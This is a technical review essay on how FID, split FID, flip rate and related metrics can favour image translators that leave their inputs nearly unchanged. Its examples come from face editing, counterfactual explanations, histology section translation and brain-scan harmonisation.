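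A generator that copies its input can still score above zero, because the classifier makes mistakes. The smile classifier in *Image-to-Image Translation with Disentangled Latent Vectors for Face Editing* (2023) is 94% accurate on real faces, so it would count about 6% of unchanged faces as successes when the opposite expression was requested. Such errors may explain part of StarGAN's 27.9% for age on CelebA, where it scored near 9% on the two other attributes. Age is harder to judge from a photograph than gender, and the RMIT version that scored 3.3% for gender still scored 22.1% for age. An evaluator can measure the score that copying would get by running the classifier on the untranslated inputs.

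High accuracy can also mislead when the images are adversarial examples, which contain changes too slight for people to notice that alter a classifier's answer. *High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) describes this danger in MaskFaceGAN, a method that edits a face by adjusting a generator's inputs until a classifier detects the requested attribute. Some of those inputs control fine detail such as freckles and strands of hair. Adjusting them without restriction can make the classifier detect the attribute in images that do not show it, so MaskFaceGAN adjusts them without using the classifier.

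Because MaskFaceGAN directly optimises a classifier's output, its developers considered accuracy an unfair basis for comparing it with rivals and used FID and human ratings instead. FID brought back the problem of small changes. MaskFaceGAN had the lowest FID for every attribute they listed except straight and wavy hair, where STGAN, an earlier face editor, had a lower one. On the CelebA-HQ faces, STGAN scored 43.62 for straight hair and 48.65 for wavy hair, against MaskFaceGAN's 52.58 and 59.83. The developers attribute this to STGAN changing the hair only slightly, which preserved image quality without making the attribute convincing. Raters on CelebA-HQ preferred MaskFaceGAN for both attributes, but on another collection, Helen, they put STGAN slightly ahead for straight hair.

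Kaneko and Harada trained their scoring classifier separately from the translators, which makes it less likely that the classifier counts changes people can't see as successes. This could still happen, because two networks trained on the same photographs may respond to the same faint patterns. Target accuracy also doesn't measure whether the output is faithful to the input, so a generator that produced the same woman's portrait for every "female" request could score 100%.

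Human votes cover more of the task than a classifier does, and the two do not always agree. In the tests of *CAFE-GAN*, the classifier found the requested fringe change in 98.59% of CAFE-GAN's outputs. But when people chose the best fringe edit, the older AttGAN won with 29.34% of the votes, while CAFE-GAN received 26.37%. For baldness, where failures are easier to see, CAFE-GAN received 74.85%.

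### Reference sets since StarGAN

The CelebA result combines a 2017 translator with a pooled reference set, and work on multi-domain translation was already moving to separate reference sets. *Few-Shot Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) reports a within-class FID, under the name "mean FID", and translation accuracy from two classifiers.

Later that year, Choi, Uh and colleagues (2019) adopted a similar protocol in *StarGAN v2*. They translated each test image from a source domain into a target domain ten times, with a different random style each time. They compared the outputs with the training images of the target domain only, repeated this for every ordered pair of domains, and averaged the FIDs. The domains were male and female in CelebA-HQ, and cats, dogs and wildlife in AFHQ, a collection of animal faces that they released with the paper.

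Under this protocol, the original StarGAN scored 98.4 on CelebA-HQ, and its sample output changes the face only locally, by adding make-up. Replacing the discriminator with one that has a separate output for each domain lowered the FID to 91.4 and allowed the generator to alter the overall structure of the face. The new discriminator judges whether an image is a real member of the requested domain, so it can reject an unchanged photograph of a man when the requested domain is women. StarGAN v2 therefore discourages copying in training as well as in evaluation.

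The full StarGAN v2 scored 13.7, but the drop from 98.4 overstates the improvement. One intermediate step took the score from 80.5 to 32.3, which Choi, Uh and colleagues attribute to evaluating ten outputs per input instead of one. Their table also compares real test images with real training images, giving an FID of 14.8 on CelebA-HQ and 12.9 on AFHQ. A copy baseline would instead compare untranslated men with women, or untranslated cats with dogs. StarGAN v2's translated faces scored better than the real ones, but the researchers warn that there were too few test images for the real-image figures to be reliable.

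Separate reference sets became common in later work. *Rethinking the Truly Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) takes its source images from every class except the target, so an unchanged image is never in the target class. For ten classes of animal face, it translates 18 images from each of the other nine classes in the style of each of five reference images, which gives 810 outputs per target class. However, in its experiments with few labels, it reports the average of the five best scores reached during training, which could favour versions of the model that change the image too little. *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) says that it uses class-wise FID on AFHQ to penalise models that produce realistic reconstructions of their inputs. It also measures target accuracy with a separate classifier.

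Recent papers differ mainly in how they combine the FID scores for different translation directions. *UniCycleFlow* averages ten directions with equal weight. *Universal Multi-Domain Translation via Diffusion Routers* (2025) lists both directions for each pair of domains. One of its baselines, Rectified Flow, scored 17.32 in one direction between depth maps and colour images and 112.64 in the other. Averaging the two would give about 65, which is far from both scores.

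When the sets contain only target-domain images and the domains clearly differ, FID can expose generators that preserve too much of the input, which is the opposite of the CelebA result. *TReFT* (2025) compares methods that turn day scenes into night and night scenes into day. Plug&Play and InstructPix2Pix kept the structure of the input best but had much worse FIDs, which the paper interprets as poor translation between the domains.

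Some evaluators still use evidence beyond set-level scores. *Language-Grounded Multi-Domain Image Translation via Semantic Difference Guidance* (2026), which changes up to three attributes of a driving scene at once, adds human judgments of whether each attribute is correct, because the standard metrics can stay stable when the results differ. The older kind of comparison is also still in use. *Image-to-Image Translation with Disentangled Latent Vectors for Face Editing* describes its FID as the distance between "original and generated images". If the originals are the inputs, a generator that returned every face unchanged would have an FID of 0.

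## Counterfactual explanations: small edits compared with their own originals

Counterfactual explanations are small edits to an image that reveal what a classifier responds to. Researchers who study them often compute FID between the edited images and their originals. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) argued that this favours methods that leave most pixels unchanged. They proposed comparing the edited images with a separate group of photographs instead, which is known as split FID, or sFID.

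### The smallest edit that changes a decision

If a classifier labels a portrait "not smiling", a counterfactual explanation might be the same portrait with the corners of the mouth raised. The edit should be as small as possible, look realistic and change the classifier's output. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the usual objective as a search for the image x′ that minimises

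λc L(f(x′), y′) + λd d(x′, x)

where x is the original image, f is the classifier and y′ is the requested class. L is a penalty that falls as the classifier becomes more confident that x′ belongs to y′, d is a distance between the two images, and λc and λd are weights. This is image translation with an explicit penalty for change. Returning x unchanged makes the second part zero but leaves the first part large.

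Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of their edits from "young" to "old" added a frown. They photographed a person before and after frowning, and the classifier's prediction changed from young to old. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) edited features such as pacemakers in chest X-rays to find out whether a classifier relies on them to diagnose disease.

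The edit has to be realistic because an adversarial change, too faint for people to see, would explain nothing. ACE, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, guards against such changes with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. ACE adds some noise to the photograph, cleans it with the diffusion model and runs the classifier on the result. It then adjusts the photograph to bring the classifier's output closer to the requested class, and repeats. The cleaning tends to remove faint patterns, so the adjustments have to be more substantial. A final stage finds the areas that changed most and restores the original content everywhere else, so most of an ACE output is, by design, the input photograph.

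### Why copies score better than fresh photographs

If an evaluator compares n photographs with themselves, the means and covariances match exactly and FID is 0. If the evaluator instead compares them with n new photographs from the same source, FID is above 0, because two finite samples almost never have the same average. Each sample mean varies around the true mean with covariance C/n. The difference between two independent sample means has covariance 2C/n, and its expected squared length is

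2 Tr(C) / n

With 2,048 features of variance 1 and n = 1,000, this comes to 4,096 / 1,000, or about 4.1. The copied set scores better than fresh photographs, although no edited image can be more realistic than a real one.

The trace term in the FID formula usually adds far more to the score than the difference in means, because the covariance of 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million separate values. A sample of 1,000 images has no variance in more than half of the 2,048 dimensions, and a second sample lacks variance in different ones. For d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, the trace term is about d(d + 1)/(2n) when n is large. With n = 50,000 that is about 42, while the means contribute only 0.08. Real Inception features are strongly correlated, so actual scores are much lower. Copies compared with their own originals avoid this increase entirely.

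Small edits avoid most of it. Suppose that a method's outputs are perfectly realistic, with the same true mean and covariance as the originals, and that each feature of an edited image has a correlation of r with the same feature of its original. The expected squared distance between the two sample means is then

2(1 − r) Tr(C) / n

In the example with n = 1,000, this is about 2.0 for r = 0.5 and 0.04 for r = 0.99. The two methods produce equally realistic images, but the one that changes the originals less gets the better score. Farid and colleagues describe the result as a strong bias towards methods that "barely alter the pixels".

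FID depends on sample size even when the two sets share no images. Bińkowski and colleagues proved in 2018 that no unbiased estimator of FID exists, and gave an example of two distributions that FID ranks in the wrong order when computed from finite samples. Chong and Forsyth (2020), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them*, showed that the size of the bias depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for every method does not make the comparison fair. They instead compute FID at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/n, where n is the number of images, and extend a fitted straight line to 1/n = 0 to estimate FID for infinitely many images. For example, if FID is 12 with 5,000 images and 10 with 10,000, the estimate is 8.

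In principle, this extrapolation would also remove the advantage of small edits in the example above, because that advantage shrinks as the sample grows. But tests of counterfactual explanations often use too few images for it. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2,000 validation images of CelebA-HQ, which is fewer than the number of Inception features, and a straight line is a poor approximation for such small samples. Extrapolation also does not penalise copying, because exact copies score 0 against their own originals at every sample size.

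### Comparing with the other half

Split FID removes the overlap between the edited images and the reference set. Farid and colleagues describe the calculation as follows:

1. Divide the original images into two halves, A and B.
2. Edit the images in A and compute the FID between the results and the untouched images in B.
3. Edit the images in B and compute the FID between the results and the untouched images in A.
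4. Average the two scores.

Jeanneret and colleagues edit one part, compare it with the other, repeat the process ten times and take the mean. Repetition is useful because, as Luu and colleagues point out, sFID varies with the way the evaluator divides the images. (Papers on image generation also use the abbreviation sFID for an unrelated measure based on spatial Inception features.)

An edited image's resemblance to its own original no longer lowers the distance, because the original is not in the reference half. However, each comparison uses only half the images, so sFID contains more sampling noise than an ordinary FID computed on the full set. If the FID is 3 and the sFID is 20, much of the 20 may be distance that would also exist between two halves of untouched photographs. The increase therefore does not mean that the images are much less realistic than they seemed.

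Researchers compared edited images with separate images before the method had a name. The 2020 CAFE-GAN paper compared edited faces with the other half of the CelebA test set. In *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals*, Vercheval and Pižurica (2021) compared 2,048 edited CelebA faces with 2,048 other test images. Their model, a variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short code with several layers, from coarse to fine, and rebuilds the image from that code. To change the apparent sex of a face, they alter the coarse layer and reduce the influence of the original photograph on the finer ones.

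Faces that the model rebuilt without any requested change had an FID of 48.1, while the edited faces had 66.0. The rebuilt faces scored better even though the use of separate reference images had removed the advantage of overlap. The edited faces kept nothing of the original's finer layers, and all of them changed the classifier's decision. When the finer layers kept their full influence, only 13.9% of the edits changed the decision.

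### How far the rankings change

The table shows results on CelebA-HQ for adding or removing a smile and for changing apparent age. DiME, an earlier method by Jeanneret and colleagues, guides a diffusion model with the classifier but does not restore unchanged areas afterwards. ACE has two versions, one measuring distance from the original by absolute differences (ℓ1) and the other by squared differences (ℓ2). The table uses the text-guided version of LDCE, by Farid and colleagues. ECED, by Luu and colleagues, edits only a region that a heat map marks as important to the classifier. The DiME and ACE scores come from Jeanneret and colleagues, and the LDCE and ECED scores come from those methods' developers.

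| Method | Smile, FID | Smile, sFID | Age, FID | Age, sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE ℓ1 | 3.21 | 20.2 | 5.31 | 21.7 |
| ACE ℓ2 | 6.93 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| ECED | 7.56 | 24.9 | 12.4 | 31.6 |
| LDCE | 13.6 | 25.8 | 14.2 | 25.6 |
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 27.8 |

For smiles, FID and sFID rank the five methods in the same order, but ACE ℓ1's lead over DiME is 14.9 points on FID and only 7.5 on sFID. For age, ACE ℓ1 is first on both measures, but ECED drops from second on FID to last on sFID, while DiME rises from last to third. ECED explains a different classifier from the other four methods, so its result calls for some caution.

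Switching from FID to sFID narrows the gap even more on BDD-OIA, a collection of traffic scenes. ACE ℓ1 has an FID of 2.09 and DiME 13.70, a difference of 11.6 points, but their sFIDs of 22.13 and 26.06 differ by only 3.9. ACE alters small patches of these scenes, for instance by adding traffic-light colours to buildings, so its FID is much lower when the originals are in the comparison set.

Jeanneret and colleagues found a smaller reversal when they compared different stages of ACE on CelebA age edits. The unrefined images from the first stage sometimes contain visible artefacts, yet they had a better FID (3.93) than images that had passed through the diffusion model once more (4.23). On sFID the order was reversed, with 6.71 for the first stage and 6.20 for the refined images.

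In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran DiME and ACE alongside their own method, CECAS. CECAS is designed to avoid changing features that merely accompany the requested one. Their flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the requested class.

| Edit and method | Flip rate | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
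| Smile, CECAS | 97.85% | 3.9 | 26.58 |
| Smile, ACE | 77.50% | 5.9 | 38.20 |
| Smile, DiME | 90.00% | 15.8 | 26.79 |
| Age, CECAS | 96.15% | 5.6 | 27.84 |
| Age, ACE | 63.45% | 9.7 | 33.95 |
| Age, DiME | 94.55% | 17.8 | 26.54 |

For age, DiME has by far the worst FID but the best sFID. ACE ranks second on FID but last on sFID for both edits. Its sFID of 38.20 for smiles is also much worse than the 20.2 and 22.0 that Jeanneret and colleagues reported for its two versions. Its flip rate is also below the success rates of at least 95% that they reported on their face and traffic benchmarks, so the two teams probably ran ACE with different settings.

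Splitting the images does not always change the ranking. Farid and colleagues compared five methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and FID and sFID ranked them identically. Each method's sFID was between 5.0 and 6.0 points higher than its FID, which suggests that no method benefited much more than the others from overlap. None of the five restores the original pixels as ACE does. The order did change when Farid and colleagues compared LDCE with ACE on edits that turn cheetahs into cougars and vice versa. ACE ℓ1 had a slightly better FID than the version of LDCE guided by class labels (70.2 against 71.0) but a worse sFID (100.5 against 91.8).

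FID and sFID scores are not comparable between papers. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) reports an FID of 33.1 and an sFID of 43.9 on edits between zebras and sorrel horses for DVCE, a method that uses a second classifier to keep its edits meaningful. Luu and colleagues ran DVCE on the same pair of classes and obtained 124.9 and 154.9. The two teams explained different classifiers, but the number of images may also have contributed to the difference.

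Sample size may also distort Sobieski and colleagues' comparison with ACE. They used about 2,000 images per task for their method, RCSB, but took ACE's scores from earlier work. Farid and colleagues call ACE's ImageNet test a smaller protocol, and the flip rates from that test are all whole percentages, as a test on 100 images would produce. If the test was that small, part of the gap between ACE's best FID of 67.7 and RCSB's 8.0 comes from sample size. The comparison with DVCE is fairer because Sobieski and colleagues ran DVCE under their own protocol.

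### Why sFID needs a flip rate beside it

Splitting the images removes the overlap, but the reference half still pools both classes, so sFID has the same weakness as the pooled reference sets described earlier. Unchanged images from half A score as well against half B as new photographs would, and on average even a perfect editor cannot score better.

The flip rate fills this gap. For N edited images it is

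FR = (number of images with f(x′) = y′) / N

where f is the classifier under explanation, not an independent one as in target accuracy. If the evaluator always requests a class other than the classifier's current answer, copying has a flip rate of exactly 0, because the same classifier gives the same answer to the same image.

Sobieski and colleagues' results show why sFID alone is not enough. RCSB erases a region of an image and refills it under the classifier's guidance, leaving the rest of the image untouched. The table gives their results for edits between zebras and sorrel horses. They chose the region from the parts of the image that mattered most to the classifier in three rows, and used masks of arbitrary shape and position in two.

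| Region open to editing | Flip rate | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole animal | 98.9% | 32.8 | 41.5 |
| Most influential 30% of the image | 99.7% | 13.0 | 20.4 |
| Most influential 20% | 97.4% | 9.51 | 17.4 |
| Most influential 10% | 94.7% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| Arbitrary mask, 20–30% of the image | 92.2% | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| Arbitrary mask, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 6.7 | 15.0 |

From the second row down, FID and sFID improve as the flip rate falls, and the edits that fail most often have the best scores on both measures. Sobieski and colleagues explain that arbitrary masks often miss the pixels that matter to the classifier, so RCSB may leave much of the masked region unchanged, which "boosts the realism evaluation". The rows also differ in other settings, and the whole-animal test used fewer images, which probably raised its FID and sFID.

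Failed edits can also damage the picture, as with the face translators. Sobieski and colleagues compared eleven techniques for finding the influential region. The technique with the lowest flip rate, 86.0%, had an sFID of 21.7, worse than the 17.0 of another with a flip rate of 97.9%.

Methods should therefore have similar flip rates before anyone compares their realism. With its default settings, DiME changed the classifier's decision for only 41% of CelebA-HQ images. Jeanneret and colleagues increased the weight on the requested class until the rate reached 97% before comparing DiME with ACE. They also computed ordinary FID only on edits that succeeded. This excludes exact copies but not very small edits that happen to work. It also means that a method that fails on difficult images is scored only on the easier ones.

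Evaluators also need to measure the flip rate on the finished image. Weng and colleagues point out that ACE's last stage restores parts of the photograph without guidance from the classifier, so it can undo a successful edit.

The flip rate has the same problem as classifier accuracy had for MaskFaceGAN, because these methods also optimise against the classifier that scores them. When Farid and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient directly in the compressed space of an autoencoder, they produced only imperceptible changes. If such changes flip the classifier's decision, a generator can have a high flip rate, an FID near 0 and an sFID near the floor without making a visible edit. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) adds a separate measure of whether the flips are non-adversarial. Removing the part of its method that keeps edited images close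 to real ones sharply lowered this measure.

Qiao and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the edits from 1 to 10 on whether they made the requested change, changed little else, stayed close to the original and looked realistic. For age edits on CelebA-HQ, the average was 6.19 for CECAS, 5.76 for ACE and 3.95 for DiME, so DiME came last despite having the best sFID. Two of the four criteria reward small changes, which favours ACE over DiME, so the average does not show which method's images are more realistic.

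## Tissue sections and cats: the same under-translation ranked second and last

In two of the tests in the *PRISM* study, the translator CUT changed its inputs very little. Its FID was the second best of six methods on images of breast tissue and the worst on cats it was meant to turn into dogs. Yoshai and Shaked retrained every method on the same images and scored them with the same software, so differences in data or scoring cannot explain the reversal. A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of breast image already lie close together in Inception's features, while cats and dogs do not.

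### Frozen and permanent sections

When surgeons need a diagnosis during an operation, a pathologist examines a frozen section. *Enhancing frozen histological section images using permanent-section-guided deep learning with nuclei attention* (Yoshai, Goldinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians freeze the tissue at about −20 to −30 °C and cut it into thin slices. This takes minutes, but it often leaves gaps and other damage, and the cell nuclei show little internal detail. For a permanent section, technicians fix the tissue in formalin, remove the water with alcohol and embed the tissue in paraffin wax before slicing it. This produces much better images but takes between half a day and three days.

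A program that translated frozen sections into permanent-looking ones could supply the better picture during surgery. Developers train on unpaired sections, often from the same patients, because nobody can prepare the same slice both ways. The translation should preserve most of the input, including the layout of the tissue and the position of each nucleus, but change the colour, fine texture and freezing damage. A good translation will therefore resemble the input, and so will an image that the program has barely changed.

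### How CUT ties its output to the input

CUT stands for contrastive unpaired translation. Like CycleGAN, it trains a generator against a discriminator, but it does without the round trip back to the source domain. It compares small patches of the output with patches of the input instead. Ozyoruk, Can and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Frozen Section to FFPE Translation*, built their own method, AI-FFPE, on CUT and give the loss for one output patch as

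−log( exp(v·v⁺/ν) / (exp(v·v⁺/ν) + Σ exp(v·v⁻/ν)) )

where v is a list of features for the output patch, v⁺ is the list for the input patch at the same position, and each v⁻ belongs to an input patch somewhere else. The constant ν is 0.07. Every list has length 1, so v·v⁺ reaches its maximum of 1 when the two patches have identical features.

Suppose there are 100 other patches, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the output patch. If the generator has copied the input, v·v⁺ is 1 and the loss is about 0.08. If it has changed the patch enough to lower v·v⁺ to 0.7, the loss is about 1.9. The features are learned, so a dog's ear can in principle come to match the cat's ear it replaced, but a copied patch matches from the start.

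AI-FFPE adds a second penalty, the absolute difference between input and output pixels, which is zero when the output copies the input. On lung tissue it had an FID of 28.15, against 35.49 for CUT and 39.19 for CycleGAN. On brain tissue the scores were 29.81, 32.28 and 69.43. AI-FFPE also has an extra component that directs the network to damaged areas, so its lead may not be due to the penalty. Still, CUT beat CycleGAN on both organs, as it later did on breast tissue. Ozyoruk and colleagues compared these FIDs only with one another, not with the FID of the untouched frozen sections.

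### One translator on two tasks

Yoshai and Shaked compared PRISM with CUT, CycleGAN and three diffusion-related methods: UNSB, EGSDE and a version of SDEdit, which adds noise to the source image and then removes it using a model of the target domain. For each method, they kept the saved version with the best FID on validation images. The table gives FID and, in brackets, KID multiplied by 1,000.

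| Method | Breast, frozen to permanent | Cat to dog |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.8 (24.7) | 76.9 (27.0) |
| CUT | 56.1 (32.7) | 162.3 (101.5) |
| UNSB | 65.5 (42.1) | 128.6 (86.4) |
| CycleGAN | 74.6 (52.1) | 115.0 (70.1) |
| SDEdit-style | 139.5 (119.8) | 107.5 (65.0) |
| EGSDE | 171.5 (162.5) | 109.2 (66.7) |

PRISM ranks first in both columns. The order of the other five methods is almost exactly reversed from one column to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.9. KID gives the same ranking as FID on each task.

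CUT's outputs stayed close to their inputs in both tests. On breast tissue, the average LPIPS distance between input and output was 0.09 and the DINO similarity was 0.95, compared with 0.26 and 0.83 for CycleGAN. On cats, CUT had an LPIPS of 0.16 and a DINO similarity of 0.87, while CycleGAN had 0.34 and 0.46. In the sample pictures, the cats that CUT was meant to turn into dogs still look like cats.

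If the distance between the domains explains the reversal, the copy baseline should be much lower for breast tissue than for cats. Yoshai and Shaked list no copy baseline for either task, but CUT's scores set limits on it. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the root of the copy baseline can differ from the root of CUT's score by at most the root of the FID between CUT's inputs and its outputs. If that last FID were 4 on both tasks, an invented figure, the copy baseline would lie between (7.49 − 2)² ≈ 30 and (7.49 + 2)² ≈ 90 for breast tissue, and between (12.74 − 2)² ≈ 115 and (12.74 + 2)² ≈ 217 for cats. A much larger figure would make the two ranges overlap.

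Sample size accounts for some of the difference between the columns. The cat test used 500 cats and 500 dogs, while the breast test used 4,475 frozen and 3,550 permanent images. But CUT's KID, which sample size does not bias, was also about three times as high on cats as on breast tissue.

An experiment within PRISM gives more direct evidence. PRISM begins each translation from a mixture of the source image and a second ingredient. A setting called α determines what the second ingredient contains. At α = 0 it is random noise, and at α = 1 it is the spatial pattern of the source image with the colour and contrast statistics of the target domain. Raising α therefore anchors the output more firmly to the input. Yoshai and Shaked varied only this setting on the cat-to-dog task:

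| α | FID | DINO similarity to the input | LPIPS from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3 | 0.189 | 0.520 |
| 0.25 | 82.3 | 0.342 | 0.442 |
| 0.5 | 101.3 | 0.543 | 0.345 |
| 0.75 | 110.3 | 0.614 | 0.327 |
| 1 | 124.2 | 0.639 | 0.327 |

FID worsened at every step as the outputs came to resemble the cats more. KID improved slightly between the first two settings, from 34.6 to 31.8, then rose to 60.6. At α = 1 the outputs were still further from their inputs than CUT's were, which fits with CUT's even higher FID.

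Anchoring had the opposite effect on breast tissue. When Yoshai and Shaked replaced the recoloured source pattern with random noise, FID rose from 103.6 to 125.7. Both versions had the same training run, which was shorter than the one for the main results. The model has to redraw a dog's face in any case, but noise also forces it to redraw tissue that it could have kept. On tissue, that harm can outweigh the benefit of the extra freedom.

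Two other tasks in the same study broadly fit this account. CUT again ranked second of five at turning day scenes into night scenes, with an FID of 97.7. In virtual staining, which adds strong colours to images of pale, undyed tissue, it ranked third with 71.0, behind CycleGAN at 49.2 and PRISM at 50.8. The SDEdit-style method barely coloured the tissue and scored 324.4, so FID can reveal under-translation in pathology when the missing change is large. Without similarity figures for these two tasks, it is uncertain how closely CUT's outputs matched its inputs.

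### Counting nuclei

For tissue, Yoshai and Shaked add a nuclei preservation score. A detector finds the nuclei in the source image and in the output, using the part of the colour that comes from haematoxylin. The score is the F1 measure of agreement between the two sets:

F1 = 2m / (s + g)

where s is the number of nuclei in the source, g is the number in the output and m is the number that match. A copy scores 1.0, as they point out, so they read the score together with the ratio g/s, which should also be 1.0. EGSDE shows why the ratio is useful. Its outputs contained 3.32 times as many nuclei as the inputs, an obvious sign of invention.

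However, a copy of the input also has a perfect count ratio. Together, the two measures can detect a method that adds or loses nuclei, but not one that returns its input unchanged.

The count ratio can also be close to 1 when many individual nuclei are wrong. PRISM had the ratio closest to 1, at 0.93, but its preservation score was 0.582. CUT had a ratio of 1.26 and a preservation score of 0.691. If these averages described a single section with 100 nuclei, CUT's output would contain 126 nuclei, about 78 of them matching originals. PRISM's would contain 93, about 56 of them matching. PRISM would have lost about 44 nuclei and added about 37, which nearly cancel in the count. Some of the mismatches may be detector errors, because changing the stain can affect which nuclei the software finds. With a different detector, StarDist, PRISM's ratio was 1.12 instead of 0.93.

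Yoshai and Shaked interpret the higher preservation scores of CUT and CycleGAN as signs of under-translation. Their similarity figures support this for CUT but not for CycleGAN. PRISM's breast images were closer to the frozen sections than CycleGAN's on LPIPS (0.21 against 0.26), DINO similarity (0.90 against 0.83) and, slightly, multi-scale SSIM (0.83 against 0.82).

Keeping the nuclei does not guarantee a good FID on breast tissue either. PRISM has a gate, a set of numbers that determine how much of each image feature to keep. When one number controlled the whole image, the preservation score was 0.790 and FID was 74.1. With a separate number for each feature, the preservation score fell to 0.701 but FID improved to 49.1. The first version presumably left freezing artefacts in place or blurred what it kept. CUT's good FID must therefore come from more than preservation, perhaps from a modest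 correction of colour and texture that brought the images nearer to the target without damaging them. That may even be the right amount of change, but automated scores cannot determine whether it is.

No pathologist judged PRISM's images, and Yoshai and Shaked say that a blind study is necessary before anyone draws diagnostic conclusions. In earlier work by Yoshai and colleagues, a pathologist among the authors compared 826 enhanced patches of kidney tissue with the frozen originals, and found significantly better nuclear detail in 74.9% of the enhanced patches. The pathologist knew which image was which. Ozyoruk and colleagues showed 20 pathologists a mixture of real permanent sections and AI-FFPE outputs. The pathologists accepted 56% of the generated lung patches as real, and only 43.8% of the real ones. That is good evidence of realism, but the test included no untouched frozen patches,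 so we don't know how many of those the pathologists would have accepted.

Other studies of stained tissue also use measures that favour copying. *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology* (2026) covers 11 methods for making slides from different laboratories match in colour. It compares the nuclear pixels of each corrected image with those of the original, so an uncorrected image would score perfectly. *FewRef-5* (2026), a method for virtual staining, comes with an explicit warning that its PSNR and SSIM figures measure similarity to the input, not the accuracy of the stain.

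### Changing the feature network

Yoshai and Shaked warn that replacing Inception-v3, which learned from everyday photographs, with another network may not make scores for tissue more reliable. Methods that stay near the source, they write, may also obtain low distances in features from pathology networks, DINOv2 (a later version of DINO) and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

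They have an interest in this argument, because it explains in advance why a rival might beat PRISM on those measures. They report that PRISM ranks first on DINOv2 and CLIP distances for cats, but give no such distances for breast tissue. PRISM also has an advantage on the measures where it leads, because its training directly reduces a distance between outputs and target images in Inception features, which FID and KID also use, and another part of its training uses DINOv2.

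Ho, Dubey and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence in *F2FLDM*. They translated frozen kidney sections into permanent ones and included the untranslated sections in their results. They used DINOv2 and two networks trained on pathology images, HIPT-256 and ViT-DINO, to compute Fréchet distances for each patient, then averaged them across patients. They also trained a classifier on permanent sections to recognise three types of kidney cancer and ran it on the translated images. The last column gives the classifier's AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

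| Images | DINOv2 | HIPT-256 | ViT-DINO | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated frozen sections | 546.86 | 1044.24 | 1581.22 | 81.99% |
| AI-FFPE | 554.43 | 887.47 | 1243.67 | 75.46% |
| UVCGAN v2 | 513.34 | 808.47 | 1205.63 | 84.89% |
| CycleDiffusion | 621.69 | 972.96 | 1486.58 | 70.55% |
| F2FLDM, final version | 546.65 | 822.66 | 1240.07 | 94.26% |

In DINOv2 features, the untranslated sections scored better than AI-FFPE and CycleDiffusion and practically tied with the final version of F2FLDM, which improved the classifier's AUC by 12 points. In the features of both pathology networks, the untranslated sections came last by a clear margin. The warning therefore held for DINOv2 but not for the pathology networks. The result covers one organ and a handful of methods, and these distances are not comparable with ordinary FIDs.

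The pathology features had a different weakness. CycleDiffusion has a strength setting that controls how much noise it adds and removes. As Ho and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the HIPT-256 distance improved steadily from 1139 to 858, while the AUC fell from 79.65% to 60.09%. The images grew more like permanent sections but lost the information that distinguishes one cancer from another. Choosing the strength by this distance would have meant picking the images least useful for diagnosis. Training on medical images does not guarantee a better metric for generated scans either. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) cites a comparison in which networks trained on ordinary photographs agreed with experts more closely than networks trained on medical images did.

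### Published scores for doing nothing

The clearest copy baseline in ordinary Inception FID comes from brain scans. Magnetic resonance scanners at different hospitals produce images with different contrast and texture, and harmonisation tries to remove these differences without altering the anatomy. In *Diffusion based multi-domain neuroimaging harmonization method with preservation of anatomical details*, Lan, Sheikh-Bahaei and colleagues (2024) used scans from four sites and, for each site in turn, converted the scans from the other three to match it. The first row of their results gives the FID before any conversion.

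| Images | To Rotterdam | To Zurich | To Georgetown | To New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | 39.6 | 56.2 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| CycleGAN | 23.1 | 40.1 | 18.4 | 31.1 |
| Seg-Renorm | 25.9 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 28.9 |
| Diffusion model with edge map | 36.5 | 46.8 | 30.6 | 25.2 |
| Diffusion model with learned guide | 23.1 | 38.9 | 12.1 | 20.5 |

Every method scored better than the untranslated images at every site, though sometimes only slightly. The diffusion model that followed an edge map, a simple outline of the anatomy, scored 36.5 for Rotterdam. That was the worst of the four methods there, but a reader needs the untranslated score of 39.6 in the first row to see that the model removed just 8% of the distance. The same model removed a third of the distance for New York and beat both CycleGAN and Seg-Renorm. Different people were scanned at each site, so some of the distance may come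 from their brains rather than the scanners, and a perfect conversion need not reach zero.

Seg-Renorm's own paper, *Segmentation-Renormalized Deep Feature Modulation for Unpaired Image Harmonization* (2021), also gives the distances before harmonisation and omits FID for two collections too small for a reliable estimate.

A conversion can beat the copy baseline on FID without being useful. Thebille, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning-based bias transfer for overcoming laboratory differences of microscopic images*, adjusted fluorescence images of kidney tissue from one hospital to match those from another. A network trained on the second hospital's images then outlined the kidney's filtering units and certain cells inside them. Simple colour matching brought FID below its starting value but made the outlines worse. A modified CycleGAN improved both FID and the outlines, whose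 overlap with experts' outlines (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.909 to 0.923 for the filtering units and from 0.730 to 0.797 for the cells.

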